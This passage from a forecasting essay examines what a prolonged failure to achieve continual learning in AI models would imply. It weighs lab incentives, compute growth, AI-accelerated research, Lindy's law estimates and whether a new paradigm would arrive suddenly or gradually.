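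A forecaster who started with only 5% on the deep-learning-scale hypothesis, and raised the other two in proportion, would reach 36% after ten years instead of 73%. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes small advances are easy to find, and they may not be. If half of the probability for a standard breakthrough belonged to a small advance with a hazard rate of only 3%, then after ten years of failure that advance would stand at 51% and the deep-learning-scale breakthrough at 41%. A long failure is good evidence that a solution is hard to find, but much weaker evidence that the solution will replace most of what developers now do.

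### When laboratories have little need for a solution

The problem might also stay open because laboratories do well enough without solving it. Suppose this explanation starts at 20%, which reduces the other three to 24%, 40% and 16%, and has a hazard rate of 5%, since someone might find a solution anyway. After ten years of failure, engineering falls below 1% and a standard breakthrough to 15%. The deep-learning-scale hypothesis rises to only 42%, the same as the hypothesis that laboratories have little need for a solution. Including this fourth explanation therefore removes much of the apparent evidence that a breakthrough as large as deep learning is needed.

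Amodei's interview partly supports this explanation. He thought that broad training and learning within the context window might be enough for what he called a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would certainly be enough to earn AI companies trillions of dollars. He compared reading a million tokens to days or weeks of human learning, and called longer contexts an engineering problem. But he said that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

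A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that "practicality and economics" kept continual learning out of products more than technical limits did. Labs replace their leading models every few months, so they have little reason to keep an old one learning. A company that trained its own version of a model would have to repeat that training after each upgrade.

Research effort is the most direct evidence of whether a problem is too hard or not worth solving. If large companies spent heavily for ten years and still failed, lack of interest would be a poor explanation. Investors are already paying for part of the work. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its platform retrains open models on feedback from customers' own applications. Clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use it for contract analysis and business valuation.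 This shows demand for learning from deployment, though the sum is small and retraining a model for one kind of task is much easier than the six-month test.

A solution could exist but be too expensive to deploy. Suppose a demonstration system passes the invoice test but costs $400,000 a year to run, several times the employee's salary. No office would buy it, so no deployed system would pass. But the demonstration would prove that the problem was not too hard, and later engineering might make the system affordable. If no system had passed at any price, running costs could not explain the failure.

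Safety concerns could also keep a working continual learner out of use. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, warns that many methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single static model. If a laboratory tested a model in January and the model kept learning, the results would describe it less accurately by June. If safety were the main obstacle, we would expect laboratories to use such systems internally, or less cautious developers to release them. Safety concerns would not easily explain a failure shared by developers with very different attitudes to risk.

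Adequate substitutes would reduce the demand for a solution. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that good notes and long contexts will cover most practical needs. Patel still disagreed in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Wages offer a way to check whether the demand remains. Patel's December essay puts the annual pay of the world's knowledge workers in the tens of trillions of dollars. If employers in 2036 were still paying people largely for what they had learned on the job, a machine that learned the same way would be extremely valuable, and laboratories would very likely have had a reason to build one.

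Suppose that by 2036 companies have spent heavily, no demonstration has passed at any price, and customers still want one. If this outcome were a quarter as likely under the little-need hypothesis as under each of the other three, the probability of the deep-learning-scale hypothesis would rise from 42% to 61%, and the probability of little need would fall to 16%.

### What happens when computing power grows more slowly

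In his June 2025 essay, Patel argued that AGI would probably come by 2030 or take much longer. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year. He thought that growth could not continue beyond the decade because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that training could absorb. Further progress would then have to come mainly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easiest ones, at least within deep learning, so the yearly chance of AGI would drop sharply.

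If computing power grows fourfold each year, it increases 256-fold in four years. At 1.4 times a year, the same increase takes more than 16 years. This matters for continual learning because deep learning and the Transformer both needed a lot of computing power before their capabilities became clear. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thought political resistance and worried investors would probably add to the slowdown after 2028 to 2030.

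A slowdown in growth would also make a long failure weaker evidence that the solution has to be as large as deep learning. Suppose the hazard rates in the three-hypothesis example halve at the end of 2030. If the problem were still open at the end of 2036, the probability of the deep-learning-scale hypothesis would be 58% instead of 73%, because a solution would have been less likely in the last six years under every hypothesis. The chance of a solution in 2037 would still be lower, at about 5% instead of 8%.

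Patel's argument is stronger for abilities that come from larger training runs than for a missing idea, because existing computers can still run experiments when growth slows. By November 2026, Patel expected AI researchers to bring the important advances much sooner, but his earlier argument still matters if they don't.

### Progress without continual learning

A long failure need not hold back AI's other abilities. In 2026, although models still could not learn on the job, GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games with its weights fixed, and AI systems solved open problems in mathematics.

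Patel had not expected that. In December 2025 he wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. The mathematical results of 2026 fit his claim about impressiveness, but his claim about usefulness is harder to judge. In his February interview with Patel, Amodei said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code. Patel brought up a study of experienced developers who felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and later estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15% to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Neither the study nor Amodei's estimate settles the question, because the study covered 2025 tools and Amodei was judging his own company's product.

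There is less evidence about whole jobs, though Patel still couldn't hand his video editing to GPT-6. In June 2025 he had guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped then. Progress continued, so his guess remains untested.

A long failure should therefore change some forecasts more than others. Someone who defines AGI as a system that can learn any job would have to move the date back. Someone forecasting discoveries in mathematics, or the automation of programming, would have much less reason to. Patel predicts in his December essay that by 2030 models will have improved significantly at continual learning and will bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but won't have automated all knowledge work.

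### Whether AI could speed up the search

If AI makes research faster, five calendar years may contain much more than five years of ordinary work. Kokotajlo's early date for continual learning depends on this. The size of the effect depends on how much of the research AI can take over. Amodei referred to Amdahl's law, which says that if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

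1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. Even if that half took no time, the speedup would only be twofold, because the other half would take as long as before.

Research on continual learning is unusually hard to speed up because a full test takes six months. A laboratory can run many tests at once, but if it needs the results before it designs the next version, it can complete only about twenty rounds in ten years, however quickly AI writes the code. A simulated office could shorten each round, but researchers would need to know that success there carries over to real offices.

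If AI nevertheless triples the pace of research, so that five years achieve what would otherwise take fifteen, a five-year failure becomes less likely but stronger evidence for the deep-learning-scale hypothesis. In the three-hypothesis example, the chance of such a failure falls from 36% to 14%, but the probability of the deep-learning-scale hypothesis after one would be 88% instead of 48%.

This assumes that AI speeds up every kind of search equally, but AI might be better at refining known methods than at finding a new principle. If it tripled progress only on engineering and standard breakthroughs, the probability of a five-year failure would be 19%. After such a failure, the deep-learning-scale hypothesis would have a probability of 91%, because the smaller solutions would have had fifteen years' worth of effort and the search for a new principle only five.

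Patel originally doubted that an AI without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give machines that ability. A system can help design an ability it lacks, just as people who can't fly have designed aircraft. But an automated researcher might need to build up its own understanding over years of failed experiments, and in that case its limited ability to learn would slow the research.

### How soon another paradigm might arrive

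Some people argue that language models can't become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm, so it must be far away. Scott Alexander disputes the last step in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He asks how far back in the history of AI the new paradigm would have to branch off. Yann LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. In Alexander's account, neither of these leading sceptics expects to abandon deep learning completely.

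Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb behind the age-based estimates for continual learning. The Transformer was nine years old, so his median estimate for an equally large advance is about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median of sixteen years for an advance of that size. Setting *s*/(*t* + *s*) to one quarter gives *s* = *t*/3, so there is a 25% chance of an advance as large as the Transformer within three years and of one as large as deep learning within about five. He concludes that even people who believe AGI needs another deep learning should take the late 2020s and early 2030s seriously.

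He expects the true dates to be earlier, because the number of researchers has grown fast and AI may soon do research too. He also thinks companies could exploit a new idea quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and the computers needed for large models already exist.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends Lindy's Law as a default for cases of true ignorance. His example is a geyser with a sign saying it last erupted 100,000 years ago. With no other information, it would be odd to expect an eruption that afternoon.

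His readers objected that he was forecasting from a single data point. One noted that in 2018 the same rule would have predicted a new paradigm within a year. Another pointed out that the predicted date keeps moving later until the event happens. After *t* years of waiting, the rule also puts the chance of waiting at least *s* more years at *t*/(*t* + *s*), which falls too slowly for the average wait to be finite. Defenders replied that a lengthening estimate is reasonable when the rate is unknown. For example, a video game player who doesn't know how often a rare item appears should expect a longer wait the longer it fails to appear.

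But forecasters know more about AI than that player knows about the game. One reader thought the gaps between major advances were shrinking and that this trend was a better guide. In Alexander's list, the gaps between deep learning, the Transformer, chatbots and reasoning models are seven, five and two years. But the later advances are smaller, so the list isn't evidence that advances as large as deep learning are arriving faster.

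Alexander's estimate is for the next advance as large as deep learning, which might solve a problem other than continual learning. Even if it did solve continual learning, using his estimate in place of the 3% hazard rate would change the earlier example only slightly. The chance of still waiting after ten years would be 16/26, or 62%, and the probability of the deep-learning-scale hypothesis after a ten-year failure would be 69% instead of 73%.

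Alexander also argues that laboratories have had little reason to risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. If that improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried existing proposals, and then further progress at the old pace. One reader replied that smaller laboratories can't afford to compete on size, so they should already be trying these proposals. Another pointed to a new paper from a small laboratory that claimed to improve efficiency by a hundredfold or more, though others wanted to see whether the method also worked in larger models. Since some methods show their full value only in large models, a small laboratory could have the right idea without being able to prove it.

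Several readers thought the delay would last longer than a few months. One expected a worldwide economic crash and a steep fall in investment if scaling stopped. Alexander answered that progress had seemed to stall in about 2024 without causing a crash, though he agreed that a stop lasting several years would be harmful. Another reader expected a delay of six to twelve months, during which laboratories would keep improving existing models with further training.

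A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom and doom 1* was more pessimistic about the search. The commenter argued that the success of language models is the main reason people expect AGI soon, so anyone who thinks language models will fail has no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. Neuroscience has studied the brain for a long time without producing the answer. This is a fair objection to people who still expect AGI soon after rejecting the main evidence for it. But the money, computers and researchers that language models attracted would remain for at least a while, and neuroscience never had comparable resources.

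### Sudden or gradual arrival

Byrnes expects a more brain-like kind of AI to arrive suddenly. He argues in *Foom and doom 1* that most of the work on such a system comes before it is useful, so it could quickly go from irrelevant to very powerful. One reply was that developers could combine the new method with language models, or also train it on a vast number of human examples, which would make an early version useful sooner and its arrival more gradual.

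Patel also expected gradual progress, with a first version probably in 2026 and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years later. He thought learning from deployment would bring diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely encounter anything the others had missed. Yet he expected a solution to cause a huge jump in the models' value. An agent that learns almost as well as an employee may still need an employee beside it, and a slight improvement in its learning may remove that need.

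A long failure would be less reassuring if Byrnes is right than if Patel is. If progress is gradual, as Patel expects, scores on the six-month test should rise for years before a system passes, giving forecasters time to revise their dates. If Byrnes is right, scores could stay near zero until shortly before a system passes, so years of low scores would be poor evidence that no system would pass in the next year. Existing data centres are large enough that a laboratory with a working idea could train a large version without waiting for new computers, which could make the change even faster.
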